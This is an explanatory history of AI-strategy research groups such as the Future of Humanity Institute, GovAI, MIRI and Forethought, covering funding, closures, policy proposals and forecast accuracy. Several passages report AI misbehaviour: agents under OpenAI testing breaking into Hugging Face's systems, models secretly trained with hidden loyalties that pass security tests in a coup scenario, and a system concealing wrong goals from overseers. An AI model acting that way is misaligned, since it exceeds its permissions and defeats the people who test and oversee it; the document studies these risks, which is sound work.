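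The institute's researchers also did no compulsory teaching and, over time, felt less pressure to publish in journals. Sandberg thinks this allowed them to write about subjects before they became respectable, and the institute's early work on AI is evidence for his view. This freedom also made the work harder for outsiders to judge. Cremer told Ough that a good part of it was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was more positive, saying that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed up their prominence with significant research. Regular peer review would not have settled that disagreement, but it would have given the faculty and donors more evidence of the work's quality.

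Most of the institute's meetings were about ideas, and very few were about planning. This probably suited the four researchers it had in 2006, but with 40 people, much of the organising fell on a few administrators. One of them, Tanya Singh, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. Sandberg now thinks that a flexible structure is better than having little structure.

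### Other institutes at Oxford and Cambridge

The same faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. Ough cited it as evidence that an institute with a similar outlook could survive in the faculty. He described it as less zany than Bostrom's institute and easier for academics to understand. The Global Priorities Institute published many papers in peer-reviewed journals and had a working paper series.

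The comparison is weaker now because the Global Priorities Institute has also closed. Its *History of GPI* gives its dates as 2018 to 2025. It outlived Bostrom's institute by about a year, but it lasted only seven years, compared with 19. The two still operated side by side for six years, which counts against the idea that the faculty could not tolerate any institute of this kind. GPI's closure also shows that conventional publication doesn't guarantee an institute's survival. The two may have closed for different reasons.

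The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both at Cambridge, have outlasted the Future of Humanity Institute. A June 2026 copy of Ó hÉigeartaigh's EA Forum profile (username Sean_o_h) still listed him as working with both.

The older centre's founders included Huw Price, who held a chair in philosophy at Cambridge, and Martin Rees, one of the university's best-known scientists. Bostrom, by contrast, had arrived in his faculty as a postdoctoral fellow. Both centres also cover subjects that many other academics work on, such as environmental damage and the present uses of AI. These differences may have made the centres easier to host, though there are too few cases to be sure. But breadth was part of why Larks and Sempere marked the older centre down.

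### A university or independence

A university's name helps a subject most when the subject has no reputation of its own. In 2005 existential risk had no journals and few respectable supporters. Oxford's name helped Bostrom and his colleagues get a hearing from academics, Parliament and the United Nations, while Yudkowsky, who worked on the same danger outside any university, published almost nothing that academics read. The two groups differed in other ways, so Oxford's name doesn't explain all of the difference in their reception. By 2021 AI governance had its own funders and readers, and Sandberg says that GovAI has had great success since leaving Oxford.

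Hiring for this kind of work is difficult within a university. The institute had to follow Oxford's pay scale and found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy. It also struggled to hire anyone without a conventional academic career, which Sandberg says sometimes kept out people from under-represented groups. An independent organisation can set its own salaries and hire whom it likes. But it can't award doctorates, and the institute's scholarships brought it students of law, engineering, medicine and zoology.

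Independent organisations can clearly work faster than those inside a university. A forecast of a second wave is of little use once the wave has arrived, and AI research can become outdated almost as quickly. But some procedures that slow universities down exist for good reasons. The Singularity Institute, for example, had no large host to check its accounts when a contractor stole from it.

Researchers' freedom to choose a topic depends on whom they have to satisfy. A university department rewards work that its discipline recognises, while an independent nonprofit has to satisfy donors, and GovAI relied heavily on a single one. A professor with a permanent post can largely ignore both the discipline and donors. Most of the researchers at Bostrom's institute depended on donors, who paid for their work, and on the faculty, which decided whether the institute could use the money. Sandberg concludes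 that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than large sums. The £13.3 million grant suggests that donors should also ask who will control hiring.

Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. GovAI's experience suggests that the whole institute might have done better by leaving Oxford then, while it still had its staff. But Oxford might not have let it take its money, and its range of interests, from AI to alien life, would have been harder to explain to new donors than GovAI's focus on governance.

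### Where the people and the research went

The institute's research on AI governance had already left with GovAI. Ord took a post in AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. By 2025, according to Ough, Ord was also at Forethought, as was Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar. Forethought is an independent nonprofit in Oxford, and its agenda on the transition to superintelligence is probably the closest successor to the institute's work on AI strategy.

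Technical work on AI safety moved largely into companies. Jan Leike, who had spent time at the institute, led alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to develop safe AI. Eric Drexler continued to work on AI strategy, and Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where he can study almost as wide a range of subjects as before.

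Bostrom did not look for another university post, and said he had had his fill of academia. He now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a small organisation. The Oxford institute used "macrostrategy" to mean the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-run prospects.

Ough counts dozens of former staff at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. The short contracts partly explain this, since the institute kept only about 30% of the people it hired. Some of them would no doubt have worked on AI anyway. Ough thinks that AI governance would still have emerged without the institute, but later and with fewer trained people. That is plausible, though he doesn't estimate how much later.

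Oxford said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the institute's work. Within four months of the closure, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about a future with AI. Ough assumes that the university meant the lab as a replacement, with entirely new staff and much more classical philosophy.

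## 2022–2026: who does this work after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and ministers, generals and newspapers soon took an interest in questions that a few dozen researchers had studied for years. The field had lost its newest large funder less than three weeks earlier. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had started in February 2022 and planned to spend at least $100 million that year. By June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments in AI, pandemic prevention and other subjects. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments.

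A bankruptcy court can order recipients to return recent gifts, so some organisations gave back money they had already received or left it unspent.

### Funders and closures

The collapse made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which gave about $46 million for AI safety in 2023, counting technical research as well as strategy. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names three large funders: Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money; and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

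Coefficient Giving also influences where other donors give. According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Coefficient Giving and Longview had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors in their networks. A new group that fails to impress these two evaluators may struggle to reach other donors.

There are exceptions. Forethought itself started in mid-2024 with money from two wealthy donors. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, relies mainly on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. The Future of Life Institute hardly needs to raise money. In 2024 its income was about $85,000 and it spent $17.4 million, nearly half of it on grants to others, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. It covered the difference from an endowment that the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin provided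 in 2021. An endowment protects an organisation from pressure by funders, but it also removes the most obvious check on poor work.

Tallinn sits on that institute's board as well, so a handful of people still account for much of the money.

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and the Global Priorities Institute ended in 2025. Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team, which wrote long reports on AI timelines and risk, no longer exists either, according to Forethought's *Donate* page. All three could spend years on broad questions with no immediate customer. Most of the groups that have grown since 2022 work on narrower questions for officials or companies who want an answer soon.

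### Counts of people and money

One researcher estimated that the number of full-time posts devoted to AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025. He listed organisations, looked at their websites and estimated the number of posts at each. Some organisations also publish their own figures, including GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which gives its staff numbers in its *Annual Report 2025*.

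| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time posts in technical AI safety, whole field | About 300 (2022) | About 600 (2025) |
| Full-time posts in AI governance, policy and advocacy, whole field | About 100 (2022) | About 500 (2025) |
| GovAI's full-time staff, permanent and visiting | About 30 (start of 2025) | 40 (end of 2025) |
| GovAI's research team only | 11 (start of 2025) | 17 (end of 2025) |
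| LawAI's core team | 20 (start of 2025) | 28 (end of 2025) |
| GovAI's total spending | About $6 million (2024) | $11.9 million (2025) |

The fivefold rise in governance posts is the least reliable figure. The 2025 list includes 50 posts at the European Union's AI Office and 20 at PauseAI, neither of which does strategic research in the sense used here. It omits RAND, the large American think tank, and LawAI, although both do such research. The researcher also had to guess how much of a broad organisation's work concerned advanced AI. He counted 25 posts at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but somebody who works there replied that perhaps a quarter were relevant. The technical list includes one organisation twice. The count is still good evidence that governance grew faster than technical research, because no plausible correction would reverse that.

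GovAI now has as many staff as the Future of Humanity Institute had at its peak. It moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and ran its first fellowship in Washington that October. It describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation, although it left the University of Oxford in 2021. In between, a charity called Effective Ventures handled its legal and financial affairs.

Many people want to enter the field. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and accepted fewer than one in 200. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Because fellows are chosen from so many applicants, many would probably have found such a job anyway, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of GovAI's counterfactual impact. The report also gives two figures for the number of fellows,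 74 in the introduction by Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, and 81 in the chapter on training.

### The organisations at the end of 2026

Thirteen organisations or teams pass the test for sustained strategic analysis. Forethought and the AI Futures Project began in 2024, so they only just meet its requirement of several years of work. Numbers of people that begin with "about" come from the 2025 count of jobs in AI safety, so they can be much lower than an organisation's total staff. The Leverhulme Centre's number is only a quarter of the 25 jobs counted, in line with the reply from somebody who works there.

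| Organisation | Began | People | Main question | Active as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2016 | 40 | How should companies and governments manage general-purpose AI? | Early 2026 |
| Forethought | 2024 | 13 | How can the world get through a very fast transition to superintelligence? | 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 7 | How will AI develop, and what should the United States do? | December 2026 |
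| RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI | 2023 | Not stated | What would AGI do to national security and relations between states? | 2026 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2023 | Not stated | How should the United States secure its AI and its chips? | November 2026 |
| CSET | 2019 | About 20 | How does AI affect American security and competition with China? | September 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | About 25 | How fast are AI's abilities and its use of computing power growing? | September 2026 |
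| MIRI's Technical Governance Team | 2024 | Not stated | How could countries verify a halt to AI development? | November 2025 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2013 | About 5 | How can people prevent AI from causing conflict and extreme suffering? | September 2025 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | About 3 | Which extreme risks does humanity face, and how can it reduce them? | June 2026 |
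| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | About 6 | How will AI change society, now and later? | June 2026 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2019 | About 5 | How should the British government prepare for extreme risks? | September 2025 |
| Concordia AI | 2020 | About 8 | How can China and other countries cooperate on AI safety? | September 2025 |

The ten with figures have about 130 people between them, including administrators. That is still a small field beside the companies it studies.

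The table leaves out AI Impacts, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Convergence Analysis, a small research group, because it is unclear whether any of the three still had standing staff at the end of 2026. The first two have a long public record and would have passed the test in 2020.

Forethought's funding is also less secure than its place in the table suggests. In late 2025 it had enough money to cover its basic budget of $4.1 million a year until mid-December 2026. It was asking for $2.4 million to continue until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well.

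Many of these groups now present their work as a matter of national security. In *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS gave its mission as reducing the risks of advanced AI. In the newer *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, it promises to help policymakers and industry leaders "protect innovation" while they deal with those risks, and describes its work as being at the intersection of AI, national security and geopolitics. It still refuses money from for-profit organisations. GovAI plans more research on American competitiveness. None of GovAI's current programmes covers "ideal governance", the part of Dafoe's 2018 agenda about which institutions people would choose if they could cooperate. Forethought has taken up most of that question.

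### MIRI asks governments to stop AI development

MIRI had said in December 2020 that its main line of research was not making much progress. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would put policy first, public communication second and research third. He thought it extremely unlikely that alignment researchers would succeed before somebody built a superintelligence. That May, MIRI said in its communications strategy that it aimed to convince major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Its researchers on agent foundations, the subject Open Philanthropy had reviewed in 2016, left in 2024. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

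An organisation founded to build a superintelligence now wants governments to prevent everyone from building one.

MIRI's failure to solve the problem in 20 years is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it may seem. The problem may be extremely hard, but MIRI may instead have chosen a bad approach. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's mathematics was unlikely to help with deep learning. MIRI can reply that nobody else has solved the problem either, and that its case for stopping rests on how little anyone understands about the goals of trained systems.

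In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team set out terms for a coalition of governments led by the United States and China. Members would ban training any AI system using more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. They would track the specialised chips that AI needs and move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a site that inspectors could monitor. They would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the rules harder to enforce.

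The last part is needed because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed limit on calculations gradually becomes less effective. It would also be the hardest part to check, because new ideas are harder for inspectors to find than large data centres, which can be located by their electricity use. The team concedes that the agreement would give up America's lead, might leak secrets through inspections and would cost industry a great deal, but it prefers these drawbacks to the risks of a race. It also accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

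### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project has proposed a less restrictive agreement. The group's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a governance researcher at OpenAI and became widely known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. His group then spent about a year working on what should happen instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the result, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. The plan's lead author is Thomas Larsen, whose estimates in "microdooms" appeared in the debate over charity evaluators.

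The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it by ten years. Planned Obsolescence's blog post on the plan, *total research transparency would be nice*, describes this as essentially an arms control deal. Each country regulates its own companies and can check what the other is doing.

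Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. The first is to buy time by preventing AI systems from improving AI at a runaway pace. The second is total transparency about research, so companies would publish how they train their models and what values they put into them, but customers' conversations would stay private. The third is to spread AI widely. If research is slow and open, other companies and countries can catch up, so nobody ends up with the only "army" of very capable machines.

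The fourth principle, reversibility, requires countries to be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal began. It addresses a danger that the other three principles create. The world's stock of AI chips would keep growing during the deal. If the deal collapsed after the stock had grown tenfold, the race would restart with ten times the computing power and move faster than if there had been no deal.

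Checking compliance would be fairly cheap, by the group's figures. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The group also estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. A secret project running on smuggled chips could use the published research, but Kokotajlo expects it would have too little computing power to keep up.

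Even with this slowdown, change would be faster than anything people have experienced. AI reaches the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s and stays there while researchers work on alignment. Countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and a payment to every citizen replaces lost wages.

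The main disagreement with MIRI's team is whether expert-level AI can safely help with alignment. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably fail to solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast might solve it in a few years if they were honest. MIRI's proposal would stop development long before such systems existed, so it doesn't depend on their honesty, but it leaves the work to humans.

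Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. These judgments have no published calculation behind them, but they are unusually modest for people assessing their own proposal.

A reader who admired the scenario pointed out that its weakest assumption is political. American leaders would have to believe by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that it is inseparable from relations with China, and most politicians today treat these as separate issues. The same reader asked why a government so frightened of AI companies would leave them in private hands, when American law already lets it take control of industry in an emergency. Kokotajlo has since changed part of his advice, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite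 China to match it. This would slow developers in both countries, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American ones.

### Rehearsing the crisis at RAND

RAND has tried to find out how people close to government would react to news of this kind. It has advised the American military since the 1940s and began its work on the geopolitics of AGI in December 2023, according to its *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. The team has since run hundreds of simulations for officials, company leaders and academics, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page. It pays for them from RAND's operating income and donations.

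*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials at a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China's leaders had approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for direct government help. The group then had to recommend a course of action to the president.

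Participants given the same information often disagreed because they had different beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, some of which would have bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about losing control of the technology were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. How participants defined AGI also mattered, because it determined how much time they thought the country had.

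Participants agreed more widely that the government had no quick way to tell whether the company's claim was true or whether the Chinese timetable was realistic. Many also wanted to relax energy rules and give companies access to sensitive government data, which would speed up development before anyone had settled whether speeding it up was wise.

The exercise helps identify the questions a president's decision would depend on, but six discussions can't show what a real president would do. RAND also wrote the scenario and chose the participants, and opening with a Chinese programme may have encouraged them to think in terms of a race. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) followed up the exercise in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, which looked for aims that opposing camps could share, including enough stability between rivals for other safeguards to work.

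### A coup with few accomplices

RAND's participants mostly discussed a threat from abroad. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, about leaders who might seize power in their own country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to obey and civil servants to keep the state running. Their ability to refuse is one of the main protections a democracy has, but a would-be dictator no longer needs their consent if machines can do their jobs.

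Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company might secretly train its systems to serve him, and those systems could pass every security test before a government used them in its armed forces. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to gain power over everyone else through strategy, persuasion, weapons and hacking.

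The second possibility makes this partly a technical problem, because a system with a hidden loyalty would behave normally until the right moment, and ordinary testing might miss it. Forethought recommends that companies write rules against helping anyone take power illegally, let outsiders audit their systems for secret loyalties, and make sure that no small group has sole access to the best models. It also recommends that governments buy AI for essential functions from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted system could not control all of them.

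These measures can conflict with other kinds of safety. Giving more people access to a very capable model makes a coup harder but makes theft and misuse easier. The argument is strongest if one project is far ahead and armed forces already depend on AI. If several companies have similar systems, or armies adopt them slowly, a plotter would face rivals and loyal troops with comparable tools. But the precautions would be much harder to introduce once a leader had reason to oppose them, which favours starting early.

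For 2026, Forethought planned to encourage technical research on detecting secret loyalties and to hand its military proposals to organisations with better contacts.

### From test results to a level of risk

GovAI's recent work is often more specific. AI companies test whether their models could help somebody misuse biology, but a test score doesn't measure how much danger the public faces. In December 2025, GovAI researcher Luca Righetti tried to link the two with a simple model that combined past attacks, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events.

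Righetti assumed that AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helped them plan an attack. If so, the annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimated that this would cause an average of 12,000 additional deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion.

An increase of 0.85 percentage points produces 12,000 expected deaths a year only if the average epidemic kills about 1.4 million people. The $100 billion figure implies a value of roughly $8 million per life. Someone who expects smaller epidemics can reduce the result in proportion.

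Six specialists and five forecasters with excellent records reviewed the work and produced similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain. Righetti's result is also conditional on AI providing this much help, and he did not claim that any existing AI model does. He also found that precautions could greatly reduce the risk. A regulator can still use Righetti's model to judge how large an improvement in a test score would justify new restrictions, which a general warning about bioterrorism cannot help with.

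### Government institutes

Governments began to hire their own experts in 2023. Britain set up a taskforce on the most advanced AI that summer and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology the same week.

The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The new names fit a shift in political emphasis from broad social harms towards security and, in the United States, economic competition.

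These institutes mainly test AI models. Companies give them access to a model, often before its release, and government scientists check whether it could help with hacking or producing dangerous weapons. The scientists can use classified information that no university may see. In the September 2025 count, the British institute had about 75 posts in AI safety, far more than any group in the table above, and CAISI had only about ten. Neither is a regulator, so a company can refuse to cooperate, or can release a model despite a bad result. Both also depend on ministers or presidents who can change their purpose, as the renaming shows.

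Some of the people came from the older research groups. Jade Leung, an early leader of GovAI, later worked at OpenAI. She is now the British institute's chief technology officer and advises the prime minister on AI.

The *International AI Safety Report* also came out of the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments nominate advisers, and independent experts write the text. They summarise the evidence without recommending policies, which helps countries that disagree about regulation keep supporting the project.

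### Company teams and outside measurement

The strategy teams inside AI companies have been less stable. OpenAI dissolved its team working on the long-term control of very capable AI in May 2024. That October, it disbanded the group that advised on its readiness for AGI when the group's head, Miles Brundage, left. Kokotajlo also left that year and called for companies to be more open. A company can close such a team without explaining why, and outsiders lose any work its members were not free to publish.

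Independent measurement groups provide some of the information that decision-makers lack. Garfinkel writes in GovAI's annual report that decision-makers often don't have even basic facts, such as how American and Chinese AI companies compare. Epoch AI collects data on computing power, training costs and test scores. It is a nonprofit but has accepted commissions from AI companies, including one from OpenAI for a set of difficult mathematics problems. The Future of Life Institute started an AI Safety Index in 2024, for which independent experts graded the safety practices of six companies. The panel found that none of the companies trying to build AGI had an adequate strategy for keeping it under control. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of what to grade deserves more scrutiny than Epoch's counts of chips.

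METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI systems can do without human help. It is best known for estimating a model's "time horizon". Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then test the model on the same tasks. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours. This single figure lets people compare models over several years, but it is based mostly on software tasks with clear answers. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It also runs a joint project on biological risk with RAND.

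In 2026 METR also acted as an outside investigator. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August OpenAI published its own technical report, and METR published a separate study of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Without METR's study, the public would have had to rely mainly on the two companies involved for information.

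After an air crash, government investigators in most countries can demand records and question witnesses. METR has no such powers and depends on what a company agrees to show it. GovAI's researchers have proposed that independent reviewers routinely check whether companies follow their own safety rules. These reviewers would also depend on companies' cooperation unless a law or contract guaranteed them access.

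Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo in their July interview why companies couldn't keep learning from accidents like the Hugging Face incident and fix each problem as it appeared. He answered, much as Bostrom had argued in 2014, that a system with the wrong goals could hide them until it was too late, leaving investigators with no incident to examine.

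## How the organisations' forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check Kokotajlo's warning that a system could hide its goals. Other forecasts from these organisations and their founders are much older, and some of the predicted dates have passed.

### What makes a forecast gradable

Other people can grade a forecast only if it has a date, a threshold that settles whether the event happened, and a probability. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts with verdicts, includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year. The verdict was "mostly false", with a warning that AI's uneven abilities made the claim hard to evaluate. Another forecaster made a prediction that was easier to grade, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These problems are a short list of famous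 open questions in mathematics, and none of the models solved one that year.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

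Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Three of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger its models posed in a particular area. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had been 60% for hacking, 65% for acting without human control, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

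| Area | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Acting without human control | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 0.30 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.26 |

The median forecast did slightly worse than chance. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting, especially since one company's decisions settled all three. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its ratings.

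Few forecasts about advanced AI can be scored this way. Carlsmith gave probabilities and a date, but the date, 2070, is decades away. Other claims are too vague to score. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before it could assess the prediction. On that definition, the post put the chance at about 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, since most organisations in this field have published no dated forecasts that they could be judged by.

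### Bostrom on computing power

In 1997, eight years before he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom estimated when computers would be powerful enough to match a human brain. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses two estimates of the brain's computing power. The higher one assumes a computer must simulate every neuron. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 connections each, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second of 5 bits each, which comes to roughly 10^17 operations a second. The lower one, 10^14, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked out how much computation a machine needs to do the retina's job and scaled that up to the whole brain.

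The fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. That speed would have to double about six times to reach the lower figure and 16 times to reach the higher one. Bostrom assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months, so he expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

Bostrom was right about both. In a postscript of October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 calculations a second. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 on the standard test in June 2018. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* had restated the forecast with a slower doubling time of two years and put the higher figure before 2019, about six months after Summit reached it. Bostrom also expected leading AI laboratories to have such machines within another ten years. Training GPT-4 is usually estimated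 to have taken about 2 × 10^25 calculations. If the training took three months, its developers were already using more than 10^18 a second in 2022.

However, this forecast was about hardware, and Bostrom made it by extending a trend that the whole chip industry was planning around. Hardware reaching his figure also doesn't show that the figure was right. In 2005 he noted that simulating a whole brain in the detail one Swiss project was planning would need 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a hundred times his original upper figure.

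His views on software proved less accurate. He guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning methods well enough to copy them by about 2012, but they did not. He also thought that backpropagation, a method of training a network by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors, worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use it to train networks with many billions of connections.

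In his abstract, Bostrom offered "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. Many readers would take that as a prediction. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to set out one side of the argument, and that he personally thought there was less than a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2033. He would have prevented the confusion by giving a probability in the original paper.

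### Yudkowsky's dates and Garfinkel's criticism

The dates Yudkowsky gave in his early forecasts were wrong. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI collected several of them in June 2022, in response to an essay in which Yudkowsky suggested that humanity was almost certain to die. He argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger more weight than those of others who had thought about AI for a long time.

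His clearest examples are two forecasts whose dates have passed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that the nanotechnology he feared would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 the Singularity Institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller list would look better. He put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%. He did want to, and wrote in the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that he should have said how he chose the examples and that he had not properly defended his conclusion about whom to trust.

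One critic replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed track record, and that most people with no embarrassing mistakes to list have never made a big claim. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but gave more weight to how many people had moved towards his views over the previous decade. Garfinkel answered that being original is different from being accurate. He wrote that the community already took the risk seriously, and that what mattered now was whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

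Garfinkel has the better argument on that narrower question, because people can assign a bad probability to a popular idea. He was also right to reject some people's excuse that the nanotechnology forecast was like a silly school essay, since Yudkowsky founded an organisation partly because of it. But we can't measure anyone's accuracy from a list of only failures.

In early 2022, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance, and Paul Christiano 8%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky's error was smaller (a Brier score of 0.71 against 0.85).

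### What AI researchers expected

A survey avoids relying on one person's forecast, but it needs a good sample. Open Philanthropy reviewed the early surveys in 2016 and found that most had bad samples. In some, most participants weren't AI scientists, while others surveyed enthusiasts for human-level AI or whoever attended a particular conference. The one exception was the part of a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that went to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, though only 29 replied. The median respondent gave an even chance of a machine that could do most human jobs by 2050.

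Katja Grace began a larger series of surveys at the Future of Humanity Institute and continued it at AI Impacts. Her team asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences about two milestones. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asks some participants for the year by which a milestone will have a given probability of arriving, and others for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. It then fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

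| Round | Replies | Response rate | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | About 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates for 2016 come from Longterm Wiki's *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports 45 years for tasks and 120 for occupations. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives 36.6 years for tasks. The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

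In the 2023 round, the researchers' date for the automation of every task was 2047, 69 years earlier than their date for every occupation. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The wording of the questions apparently affected the answers as much as the researchers' views of the technology did, so 2047 is at best a rough estimate. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, and some revision after a surprise is reasonable, but a change this large means the 2022 date deserved little confidence.

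Grace's team found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which makes the low response rates less of a problem than they look. People with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

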